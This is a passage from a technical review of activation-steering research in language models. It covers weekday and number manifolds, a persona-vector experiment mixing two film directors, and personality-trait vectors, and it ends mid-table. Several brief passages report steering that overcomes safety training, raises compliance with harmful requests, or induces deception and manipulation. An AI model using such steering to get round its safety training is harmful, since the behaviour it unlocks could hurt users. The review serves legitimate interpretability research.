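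The fitted curve is a representation manifold, a curve or surface that the activations for a family of concepts lie near. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary outputs. When the correct answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to "Friday" and much of the rest to the neighbouring days, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop.

The two curves allow two comparisons. One is whether distances between activations match distances between outputs along the output curve. The other is how far the steered outputs stray from the output curve. For the second comparison, the researchers took the nearest point q on the output curve for each steered output p, computed

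−ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when p and q are identical, and added up the results over the 50 points.

| Concept | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

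The correlations of 0.999 are largely a result of measuring distance along a curve. The distance from age 20 to age 60 is the sum of the 40 steps between them, in both activations and outputs. Two curves through the same 91 ages in the same order will therefore give closely related distances unless the steps are very uneven. Even a shuffled order would probably give a high correlation if both curves used it. The researchers supplied the correct order for letters and ages, but took the order of weekdays and months from the activations, so the weekday and month results are stronger evidence about the model.

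The deviations are consistently lower for the curved path, by a factor of about 2.8 on average. But each deviation is a sum over 50 points, and the straight path between weekdays deviates by an average of only 0.019 per point, which corresponds to about 98% overlap with an ordinary output.

A sudden switch from Monday to Thursday would have a total deviation close to zero, because every output along the way would be an ordinary answer. An even mixture of the two days would deviate by about 0.35 at the midpoint, and a gradual mixture along the whole path would total about 7.7. A third of the pairs join neighbouring days, whose mixtures lie close to the output curve, so gradual mixing would average around 5 across all pairs. The observed 0.93 is far lower, so the straight path between weekdays is closer to a switch than to a mixture.

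The same calculation shows a problem with using the measure to test naturalness. A model that is uncertain whether the answer is Monday or Thursday should split its probability between them. The measure counts that split as a deviation, because the researchers fitted the output curve to questions with one correct answer. It also doesn't penalise a path for skipping Tuesday and Wednesday.

### Jumps between distant days

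Along the curve, the model's most likely answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near some midpoints, unrelated words together had more probability than any single answer. Several of the researchers work at the company Goodfire, whose *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* includes a demonstration with Monday and Friday. The curved path goes forwards through the three days between them, while the straight path makes the model predict tokens that aren't days.

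The rise of unrelated words resembles the result for "Paris" and "Berlin", where averaging the logits favoured "the". The jump is harder to explain, since the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies in the direction of Tuesday and Wednesday, and Engels and colleagues found that the angle determines the answer. One likely reason is that Engels and colleagues set everything outside the circle to its average, while Wurgaft and colleagues left it unchanged. The points for the seven days can differ in up to six dimensions, and a circle uses only two.

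Suppose each day's logit is the sum of two parts. One is c times the dot product of the activation's position and the day's position on the circle. The other is s times the amount of something specific to that day. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday each get 0.20c. Monday and Thursday each get only 0.05c from the circle, plus 0.5s from the day-specific part. Once s is more than about 0.3c, Monday and Thursday have higher logits than the days in between, and the answer jumps straight from Monday to Thursday. So even a fairly weak day-specific part is enough to cause the jump, although the circle dominates any two-dimensional plot.

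The two paths also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Straight steering replaced all of it, while curved steering changed only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the question's own activation. This should not matter for weekdays and letters, because there were only 49 questions about weekdays and 48 about letters, and 64 components can capture every difference between so few activations. There were 909 questions about ages, so some of the gap between the two paths there could come from what straight steering discarded.

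The curved path also has a more basic advantage, because it passes exactly through the average activation for every value. Between Monday and Wednesday it reaches Tuesday's average, so the model unsurprisingly answers "Tuesday" when the researchers insert that activation. The experiment shows that the straight path misses this known activation, but it doesn't test whether the curve can find new ones. A stricter test would fit the curve without Tuesday's average and check whether the model still answers "Tuesday" at the right place.

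### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and could change 32 of the 64 components. The activations it found were closer to the activation curve than the starting points were, although the search did not directly optimize for this.

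R² measures how well each path matches the activation curve, and is 1 when the path lies exactly on it. The paths the search found scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while the straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. The scores count only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so a path could deviate in other directions without lowering its score. Since layer 28 is close to the output, an activation that makes the model answer "Friday" with the usual confidence probably has to resemble an ordinary activation for Friday. The result is therefore good evidence that the bend matters to the output at this layer, but weaker evidence that it matters at earlier layers.

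All four concepts have an order that the model could have learned in training. To test an order it could not have seen, the researchers assigned unrelated nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a five-by-five grid. They gave the model a long list of words from a random walk between neighboring grid points. The model's activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering along one direction of the sheet moved the predictions smoothly along a row or a column while the other coordinate stayed almost fixed. Steering along straight paths again made the predictions jump between distant points. The results were the same for a nine-by-nine grid rolled into a cylinder.

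The last test used a small network trained to predict the next video frame of Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The researchers steered the network's internal state from one position of the car to another. On the curved path, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill, but on the straight path it became blurred or had no clear position, then jumped to the end.

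The blurred frames are the informative part of this test. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But here they computed the "output" from the internal state's distance from the average state for each position, not from the predicted frames, so a close match is largely built in.

A blurred car could be a pixel-level mixture, in which the network draws a faint car everywhere the car might be. Whether that is a failure depends on what we want from the midpoint.

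### From 300 to 700

Numbers let us distinguish precisely between an intermediate value and a mixture. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so one prediction assigns a probability to every possible next number. After about 100 numbers, the prediction closely matched the bell curve behind the list. When the curve's mean varied from 300 to 700 and its standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations lay along a smooth curved path.

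The researchers then took last-layer activations from lists centred on 300 and added half the difference vector towards lists centred on 700. Their target was a bell curve centred on 500 with the same standard deviation of 100, which a geometric average would also give. An even mixture would also have a mean of 500, but each half would be centred 200 away from it, so the standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224.

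The straight path gave an output that was too wide. A spline through the averages for the intermediate means kept the output close to the target.

The width makes the straight path's output look like a mixture, but width alone can't establish that. The prediction of 100 for the geometric average assumes that the endpoint distributions have the extremely thin tails of perfect bell curves. Suppose instead that the model spreads just 1% of its probability evenly over all numbers from 0 to 999. At 700, the distribution centred on 300 is then several times higher than a pure bell curve would be, and the geometric average multiplies this by the other distribution's peak. The result is much wider:

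| Output halfway between 300 and 700 | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of a number from 450 to 550 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended bell curve | 500 | 100 | 38% |
| Geometric average of perfect bell curves | 500 | 100 | 38% |
| Geometric average with 1% spread evenly | 500 | 194 | 24% |
| Even mixture | 500 | 224 | 6% |

The last column separates the cases much better than the standard deviation does. Numbers near 500 are rare in a mixture because they fall between its two humps, whereas 500 is still the most likely number in a geometric average, even when the tails are thick. Thick tails could therefore explain the wide output without any mixing.

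The model also produces wide predictions on its own. When Sarfati and colleagues switched a list from numbers around 300 to numbers around 700, the mean of the prediction adjusted quickly, but its spread first grew and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal. When they switched back and forth several times, later transitions were faster and the activations took a more direct route. So activations in some region between the two ends of the bend do occur in ordinary runs, but the researchers did not test whether the straight path passes through that region.

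They also tried steering with linear classifiers trained to recognise each mean. Moving straight along the direction from the classifier for 300 to the one for 700 again pulled the output away from the intended family of bell curves. Following the curve that the classifiers trace from one mean to the next kept the standard deviation about right, but only for means between 300 and 500.

### In between or undecided

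The midpoint of two activations can therefore fail to give the value in between and still give something like a mixture. A distribution with humps at 300 and 700 is a failure if the goal is for the model to predict numbers around 500, but a success if the goal is for it to split its probability between 300 and 700. These two goals correspond to the earlier distinction between concept geometry and belief geometry.

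If the model represents the days themselves along the circle, it has to represent uncertainty between days somewhere else. Wurgaft and colleagues found one sign of this in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped weekday questions by how many days the model had to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The model was less certain when it had to add more days. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed a curved cylinder. Steering around a circle changed the predicted day, and the predictions were more spread out on the circles for larger additions.

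In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for uncertainty more directly in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Wurgaft and colleagues had steered. They wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly each one favoured one day over the other. They measured where the activation at the final full stop lay relative to the weekday circle.

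The activations did not move around the circle as the sentences became less certain. They moved inwards, along the spoke from one of the two days to the centre. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence committed to one day. As the sentence came to favour the other day, most activations lay near that day's spoke and moved outwards again. For days two or three apart, this left two separate clusters with a gap between them. (For neighbouring days, the spokes are too close together to tell.)

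This pattern resembles the straight path more than the curved one. The straight line from Monday to Thursday also heads inwards at first, turning only 12 degrees in its first quarter, and then heads outwards to Thursday at the end. But the uncertain sentences shortened the vector by only about a quarter, whereas the straight path shortens it by 78% at the midpoint. Ordinary uncertainty therefore explains the two ends of the straight path but not its middle, where the jump happens.

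### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

Wurgaft and colleagues found that the curved path changes the output smoothly, even between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues argue that this smoothness comes from steering late in the network. At layer 28, the activation at the end of the question already represents the answer the model is about to write, and only a few layers remain to make the change more abrupt.

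They tested this by steering around the circle at layer 2 instead, at the weekday token in sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train", and measuring the effect at the end of the sentence. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, forming seven steps that became more pronounced in later layers. On the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, steering the weekday token early also gave steps, while steering the answer position late gave a smooth change. Along a curved path, the output can therefore go through the days in the right order and still switch abruptly between them.

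This matches the plateaus that Heimersheim had also helped to discover around the activations of ordinary prompts. The researchers measured how much a small step along the circle changed the activations in a late layer. In Llama, the effect was 3.7 times as large between days as at the days themselves, and in Mistral 6.7 times. In GPT-2 XL the ratio was only 1.3, and the difference nearly vanished for steps in other directions.

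The output may change in steps because the vocabulary contains seven separate weekday tokens. To check this, the researchers removed all weekday tokens from the output and recomputed the probabilities. The effect became much smaller, but the seven steps remained.

If the point between Tuesday and Wednesday represents anything in the model, the most natural candidate is a time of day. Engels and colleagues found support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" shifted a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" shifted it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

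They then tested whether the model uses these shifts. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they steered the weekday token halfway to the next or previous day along the circle. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering the same distance outside the plane of the circle, in the direction that separates late from early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

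Activations from ordinary text also left gaps between the weekdays. In nearly 33,000 short web passages ending in a weekday, the activations at first seemed to spread across the whole plane. Most of this spread came from the preceding words, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

These results support seven states arranged in a circle rather than a continuous ring, at least for weekdays. The circle still has some use because it places neighbouring days next to each other. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of an ordinary activation, and that the high sensitivity between days could come from the particular spline they used. The spline is only an estimate of the route between two averages, and a different route might pass through more stable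 activations. Weekdays are also an unusually discrete concept, and the researchers leave tests of continuous ones, such as colour, to future work.

### Without a calendar

In all of their language experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues knew how the concepts relate to one another, and the model output the concept itself as the next token. If the model outputs "Wednesday", anyone can check whether that lies between Tuesday and Thursday. They say they have not tested refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or persuasion. These behaviours show up over whole replies, and it is less clear how their variants are ordered or whether they lie on a curve.

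With only two averages, such as one for the pirate and one for the court poet, the simplest spline is a straight line. Fitting a curve would require activations for other characters and a way to decide which of them lie between these two.

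## Halfway between two film directors: mixing two persona vectors

*Creative Collision*, a workshop paper by Sahoo and Shenk (2026), follows such a straight line between persona vectors for two film directors. They expected the Steven Spielberg vector to make a model's stories hopeful and the Martin Scorsese vector to make them dark, and they varied the balance between the two. They conclude that the Spielberg vector dominates almost the whole path, but their measurements give little support for this, because neither vector produced the expected writing when used alone.

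### The experiment

Sahoo and Shenk collected 100 excerpts for each director, 20 from each of five films, including *E.T.* and *Jurassic Park* for Spielberg and *Taxi Driver* and *Goodfellas* for Scorsese. Their neutral baseline was another 100 passages from varied stories. They used these texts to compute a persona vector for each director in a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, and scaled both vectors to length one. At layer 28, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.29.

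They then added

strength × [(1 − t)v_Spielberg + t·v_Scorsese]

to the residual stream at every token position in each of layers 20 to 38. They used five values of t (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and four strengths (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). For each of the 20 combinations, the model wrote 50 scenes of at most 200 tokens. The prompt was always the same request for "a short cinematic scene in which a character faces a moral choice".

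One classifier scored the moral tone of each scene from −1 (dark) to +1 (hopeful). Another, trained on 30% of the excerpts, estimated the probability that a scene was in Spielberg's style rather than Scorsese's. Sahoo and Shenk measured fluency with perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the unsteered model.

With m for the average of the two persona vectors and d for half the difference vector from Scorsese to Spielberg, the mix at t is

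m + (1 − 2t)d,

and at t = 0.5 only m is left, which is what the two directors share relative to ordinary stories. The excerpts came from plot synopses, screenplays and film criticism, so m may partly represent the format of such texts.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, found a similar pattern within a single author's style. They computed separate vectors for aspects such as tone, structure and figurative language. The vectors shared a large component, which plain averaging kept, but averaging partly cancelled the rest, which also carried information about the author's style.

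If the contrast between hopeful and dark lies along d, a linear model predicts that the tone darkens steadily from the Spielberg end to the Scorsese end.

### Two endpoints that did not work

Sahoo and Shenk report that at strength 1 the tone was darkest at t = 0.25, at about −0.38, and rose to about 0 with the pure Scorsese vector. They suggest that a small amount of Scorsese adds dark content without dominating the story, and that the classifier gives the resulting incoherent text a lower score.

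But the dip is doubtful. For the pure Spielberg vector, the plotted range of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from −1.0 to +0.25. Its centre is about −0.38, the same as the supposed low point, and the true mean is even lower if the plot cuts the range off at −1. So the scenes were probably already dark at the Spielberg end, and the tone was brighter at the Scorsese end, the reverse of what the vectors should do.

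They also split moral tone into a positive and a negative score, each between 0 and 1, and averaged these over all four strengths. The pure Scorsese vector scored almost 0 for positive content and almost 1 for negative content, which would make it almost as dark as possible. This is hard to reconcile with an overall tone of about 0 at strengths 1 and 1.5.

At t = 0.25 the positive score was about 0.6 and the negative score about 0.4. The abstract of *Creative Collision* on the conference website describes such mixes as "morally richer" than the writing at either end. That would be a third behaviour, but these averages can't establish it, because 30 purely hopeful scenes and 20 purely dark ones would give the same averages as 50 morally complex ones.

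The vectors did work as intended in a preliminary test, where Sahoo and Shenk steered one layer at a time at strength 1. At layer 28, the Spielberg vector raised the tone by 0.47 and the Scorsese vector lowered it by 0.50. The main experiment steered 19 layers at once. Each addition stays in the residual stream while later layers add more, so the total push could be many times larger if the vectors for neighbouring layers point in similar directions. Too much steering could explain why the expected tones disappeared. At strength 1.5, the tone was close to 0 for every value of t and barely varied between scenes.

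Steering vectors for personas of this kind often fail even before they are mixed. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. An automatic judge rated how well each reply showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and an ordinary prompt scored 89.1. For character types such as pirates, the scores were 67.1 and 88.7. As steering strength increased, its effect typically rose, peaked and then fell. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's manner but cannot supply the knowledge that a convincing imitation needs. A director's moral tone should need less knowledge than Marie Curie's biography, but its vector still has to be tested alone before it is mixed with another.

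### A default that looks like dominance

The claim that Spielberg dominates rests mainly on the style classifier. At strength 1, the classifier gave Spielberg a probability of about 1.0 at t = 0, 0.25 and 0.5, then 0.97 at t = 0.75 and 0.49 at t = 1. So even with the pure Scorsese vector (t = 1), it did not reliably assign the scenes to Scorsese.

Sahoo and Shenk offer two explanations. Training texts may contain more hopeful stories than dark ones, and later training to be helpful may push the model further in that direction. Either would make Spielberg-like writing the model's default. If so, the classifier should give a high Spielberg score to scenes written without steering, and the Spielberg vector may contribute nothing to the result. Scoring unsteered scenes would test this, but the paper reports no such scores, and the lowest strength in the experiment is 0.5. The single-layer test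 reports changes in tone but not the starting value.

The classifier may also label any unfamiliar text as Spielberg, since it has to choose one of the two directors. Its results at t = 0.5 strongly suggest this, because it gave Spielberg a score of about 1.0 at all four strengths, even though many of the scenes at strengths of 1.5 and above were no longer normal prose. The average sentence length in the mixes reached 280 to 305 tokens, although a whole scene was limited to 200, possibly because the program that counted the tokens divides text differently from the model. Even so, a scene made of a single run-on sentence has broken down, and the classifier is not recognising Spielberg's style when it confidently assigns such a scene to him.

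The result at all four strengths does not rule out a weak Scorsese vector, although Sahoo and Shenk argue that it does. The strength multiplies both vectors by the same number, so if the Scorsese vector has half the effect of the Spielberg vector at strength 1, it may still have less effect at strength 2.

Even if the classifier were reliable, its scores would not show that one persona suppresses the other. In log-odds, a score of 0.97 is about 3.5 and a score of 0.49 is about 0. A straight line through these two points reaches 7 at t = 0.5, a probability of 0.999, and is higher still at smaller t. All five scores therefore fit the linear model.

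The paper also concludes that steering a model towards undesirable content takes a larger push than steering it towards benign content. The experiment never found how large a push either director needs, so it can't support this comparison. Bas and Novak's results point the other way. In their tests, steering was about as effective as prompting for harmful behaviours such as deception and manipulation (71.3 against 69.4), and some of these were among the easiest behaviours to steer.

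### More fluent, or only shorter

At strength 2, perplexity reached about 28 with the pure Spielberg vector and about 20 with the pure Scorsese vector, but only 8 to 9 for the mixes at t = 0.25 and t = 0.5. Sahoo and Shenk attribute the mixes' lower perplexity to averaging, which shortens the vector. At t = 0.5 the vector has only 80% of its full length, so a nominal strength of 2 is an effective strength of about 1.6.

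This explanation is plausible, but it gives no reason to mix personas, because lowering the strength would also weaken the steering. Sahoo and Shenk suggest mixing as a way to keep text coherent "at equivalent total magnitude", but they made no comparison at equal magnitude. The formula also gives t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 the same length, 86% of the full vector, so if length were the only cause, both mixes should gain the same fluency. They list only 0.25 and 0.5 among the more fluent mixes.

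Low perplexity is also a poor sign of fluency here, because the mixes with run-on sentences are among those with low perplexity. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so output that has completely broken down into repetition can score better than an unusual but readable scene.

The reported geometry contains an error as well. Sahoo and Shenk measured the cosine similarity between the mixed vector and each director's vector. They report that the two curves cross near t = 0.4, at a similarity of about 0.77, and interpret the early crossing as a sign of Spielberg's greater influence. For vectors of equal length, the curves must cross at t = 0.5, where the mix contains equal amounts of both. The similarity there is √((1 + 0.29)/2) ≈ 0.80. At t = 0.4, the similarities should be 0.88 for Spielberg and 0.71 for Scorsese.

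An early crossing would also mean that the mix becomes closer to Scorsese sooner, not later. The curves could cross early if the Scorsese vector were 1.5 times as long as the other, but that would contradict the description of the method, and the similarity at the crossing would still be 0.80. The error does not directly affect the generated scenes, but it leaves some doubt about which vectors the model received.

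### Other mixtures of characters

The closest comparison, *BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had better controls. It averaged persona vectors for roles such as "creative professional" and "environmentalist" to make a model's ideas more original. It compared the average of these two with each vector alone, an unsteered model, and a prompt that asked for several roles at once.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to redesign a hospital. With the environmentalist vector, it proposed community gardens, renewable energy and less waste. With the creative professional vector, it wrote in an ornate style about a "Bioluminous Biome". With the average of the two, it proposed "Fractal Forests", gardens growing in glass domes. Pai and colleagues conclude that the content comes from the environmentalist vector and the style from the creative professional vector.

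If that is right, the two personas combine because they affect different things, which would not be true of two directors who differ in how hopeful their stories are. But even the hospital example is weak evidence that the personas combined. The creative vector alone had already produced "radiant forests", edible flowers and recycled wood, so the gardens in the mixed reply may not have come from the environmentalist. That reply is mostly ornate phrases and doesn't mention renewable energy or waste. When Pai and colleagues asked language models to divide 100 points among the personas in each reply, the mixed replies got more points for creativity than for environmentalism.

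The mix also scored higher for originality than the creative vector alone. Pai and colleagues interpret this as an interaction between the two personas. A simpler explanation is that the creative vector may work better at lower strength, which could be checked by testing it alone at half strength. Eleven volunteers rated a blend that included a third role, the futurist, and preferred it to the unsteered model. They judged originality and detail, not whether they could recognise each role, and the study did not vary the balance between roles.

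One reply in *PersonaManifold* (2026), which a later section covers, blends two personas differently. Halfway between a cautious accountant and an impulsive artist, the model writes that it would make a spreadsheet about a job offer but also "feel excited about the adventure", then goes back and forth between the two.

Older systems produced more gradual changes, but by different means. *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles* (2023) describes interpolation between style vectors from a separate model trained to represent how authors write. The interpolation ran from the style of ordinary posts by 25 Reddit users to the style of the same posts without capital letters. The generated text contained fewer capitals as the vector moved toward the second style. Removing punctuation gave a similar result. Both features have an obvious scale, unlike a blend of two directors.

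*MixingBoard* (2020), a text-generation toolkit, relied on the expectation that an interpolated vector keeps features of both endpoints, but its vectors came from a space specifically trained to be smooth. Ordinary training does not make a language model's residual stream smooth in this way.

### A fair test with two personas

A better experiment would build the vectors from the same scenes written in both styles, then test them with prompts that use other plots. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) points out that contrasting one author with others who write about different topics leaves some of the content in the vector. Sahoo and Shenk matched their excerpts by situation, such as a loss or a confrontation, but subject matter such as dinosaurs and gangsters could still have ended up in the vectors. Using the same scenes would remove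 most of the difference in content.

Next, the researchers would have to check that each vector works on its own. They would generate scenes with no steering and with each vector alone, at a range of strengths and at one layer. Layer 28 is an obvious first choice. If readers who weren't told how the scenes were steered could not recognise both directors, testing the mixes would be pointless. If they could, the researchers would choose strengths at which readers recognise the two directors equally often, because vectors of equal length may not have equal effects.

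The mixes would also need to be matched in length. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) gives a formula that scales any steering vector to a chosen fraction of the activation's own length. This makes strengths comparable between layers and restores the length that averaging removes. Running both the plain and the rescaled mix would separate the effect of length from the effect of combining personas. The control that adds each vector alone would need a weight of 0.5 for the plain midpoint and about 0.62 for the rescaled one.

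Five values of t are too few to locate a switch, so the researchers would move in steps of 0.05 and use many different prompts. They would also need more scenes, because with only 50, a true share of 50% can easily be measured as anything from 36% to 64%. With 400, the range narrows to 45% to 55%.

Readers would judge each scene without knowing how the model produced it, and could answer "Spielberg", "Scorsese", "both" or "neither". They would rate its moral tone and fluency separately. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, show that a study of this size is practical. They collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people, who judged texts steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, including zero. Human and automatic ratings of text quality correlated at 0.78 on average but only 0.16 in the worst case, so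 anyone running this experiment should check any automatic judge against human ratings first. An automatic check for repeated passages, like the one Tran and colleagues used, would catch breakdowns that perplexity misses.

The midpoint would be easier to interpret if the steered scenes were compared with scenes from an unsteered model prompted to combine both directors' styles. If readers recognise both directors in the prompted scenes but not in the steered ones, the model can combine the styles and the problem is the steering. The prompt should name the directors without including excerpts, because Tran and colleagues found that a simple prompt with a sample of the target's writing led models to copy its wording.

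The other set would be a shuffled mix of equal numbers of scenes from the two pure vectors. If the midpoint produces a mixture of whole scenes, each in one director's style, readers should give it the same pattern of answers as the shuffled set. If the model combines the two directors within a scene, more readers should answer "both" than for the shuffled set.

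## Personality traits and the assistant persona: adding vectors and moving part of the way

A personality trait is easier to test than a film director, because a judge can rate how nervous or outgoing a reply is, which lets researchers check each vector before combining it with another. Several groups have added trait vectors together in this way. Another group moved models from their default assistant persona towards other characters, which tests the difference vector instead.

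### From contrasting prompts to a trait vector

Most of this work follows a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025 as *Persona Vectors*. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used it to make ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of the "Big Five" dimensions of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The steps for each trait are:

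1. A stronger language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions for a conversation). One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. The same model writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The researchers average its activations over the replies and subtract the mean for the discouraging prompts from the mean for the encouraging ones.
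4. They add the resulting vector at one layer while the model answers the other questions, and a judge model rates the replies from 0 to 100.

The discouraging prompt may be an instruction to show the opposite trait rather than to behave neutrally. For "consistent" (here, a preference for routine and established methods), it is an instruction to give innovative and unconventional answers. The difference vector then runs between two opposites, and the unsteered model probably starts somewhere between them. If so, adding the whole vector would move the activation past the average for replies that show the trait.

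### Half the strength, but not half the trait

Feng and colleagues rated each trait at four steering strengths. In the last column below, strength 1 counts as the halfway point between no steering and strength 2.

| Trait | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Share of the change from 0 to 2 reached at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 87% |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 | 77% |
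| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 76% |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 | 64% |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 50% |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | 39% |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 37% |

Increasing the steering strength increases the trait, but not proportionally. Carelessness increases mostly in the first half of the range, and nervousness mostly in the second. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the relationship as strongly linear, because steering strength and scores on an adapted personality questionnaire had correlations above 0.9 for most traits. Correlation is a weak test of linearity, since the careless scores in the table jump by 81 points in a single step and still have a correlation of 0.93 with strength.

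The averages don't show whether the replies at strength 1 are all somewhat nervous or a mix of very nervous and calm ones, but the ratings seem sound. Three human experts scored 200 replies, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with the judge's.

Three of the ten vectors raised scores by at most about six points because the unsteered model already scored above 90 for their traits, "dependable", "calm" and "compassionate". The self-interested vector failed for a different reason, which Feng and colleagues believe is resistance from safety training. But they also steered Llama-3-8B towards the same end of agreeableness on a different test, where its replies scored 4.75 out of 5, and credited the method with overcoming safety training. The failure may be specific to Qwen or to the first set of questions.

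The effect of steering also depends on the layer. At strength 1, the careless vector produced a trait score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. Steering can also change behaviour that the trait score doesn't measure. The inventive vector raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 25.3% to 29.8%, while the consistent vector lowered it to 20.5%.

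Steering worked less well for harmful ways of responding to people in distress. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) extracted vectors for these traits from three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It left out one trait in all three models, and another in the largest, because steering had almost no measurable effect. Single vectors already made the replies incoherent at strength 2. Bas and Novak had likewise found that steering too strongly weakens the effect.

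### Two traits at once

Feng and colleagues add trait vectors without dividing by their number, so each keeps its full strength. For two vectors, this is the same as using their average at twice the steering strength. They tried it with the inventive and nervous vectors, each at strength 1, and also rated carelessness, which neither vector was meant to change:

| Steering in Qwen2.5-7B | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
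| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive vector | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous vector | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both vectors | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

Combining the two vectors lowered each intended trait's score by less than one point, and carelessness rose by exactly the sum of the rises each vector caused alone. This is good evidence that two vectors can act almost independently, and the experiment included the single-vector controls that the test with two directors lacked.

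It is less clear whether both traits appear in the same reply. If the judge rated the same replies for both traits, there must be some overlap. The averages are 87.9 and 44.8, and no score can exceed 100, so the lower of the two scores in each reply must average at least 32.7. But if each trait had its own questions, as in the tests of single vectors, the model could have been inventive on one set and nervous on the other.

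The pair was also an easy test, since the two vectors are nearly at right angles. Feng and colleagues call their vectors "approximately orthogonal", but the cosine similarity is 0.75 between calm and dependable and −0.71 between calm and careless. Combining calm and careless would be a much harder test, because if their vectors are equally long, their average is 38% as long as either one.

However, cosine similarity does not reliably predict interference in behaviour. The nervous and careless vectors have a similarity of 0.60, so if they are equally long, the nervous vector at strength 2 moves the activation further in the careless direction than the careless vector does at strength 1. Yet the nervous vector at strength 2 raises carelessness by only 15 points, compared with 81 for the careless vector at strength 1.

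In a second test, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. The extraversion score stayed between 84.2 and 86.1, while agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4. They conclude that the two traits are causally independent, but their earlier results suggest otherwise. Subtracting the compassionate vector alone lowered the compassion score from 90.8 to 71.8. With the outgoing vector also active, the score fell only from 91.0 to 85.3. If the effects added up, the second drop would also have been about 19 points.

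Feng and colleagues also built a system that chooses new strengths for the trait vectors at every turn of a conversation. With Qwen2.5-7B, a judge preferred its replies to the unsteered model's 83.4% of the time. Allowing only −1, 0 and 1 as strengths reduced this to 75.2%, which they take as evidence that fine gradations matter. But the restriction also lowered the maximum strength from 2 to 1, so the drop could come from weaker steering.

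### Re-fitting each vector after the last

A different group found severe interference between trait vectors. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026), each Big Five dimension has a slider that sets the strength of one vector. The researchers train a linear classifier to separate activations for texts high in a trait from those for texts low in it, and use the direction of separation as the vector. Vectors for different traits can use different layers.

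Hoppe and colleagues argue that such vectors interfere because each classifier is trained on unsteered activations. Once the first slider has shifted the activations, the second vector acts on inputs unlike any in its training data. They therefore fit the vectors in sequence, training the second classifier on a mix of unsteered activations and activations that the first vector has shifted by random amounts. The training data for later classifiers also includes shifts from all the earlier vectors.

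They tested this on Llama-3-8B, aiming for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness all at once. The trait scores run from 1 to 5:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
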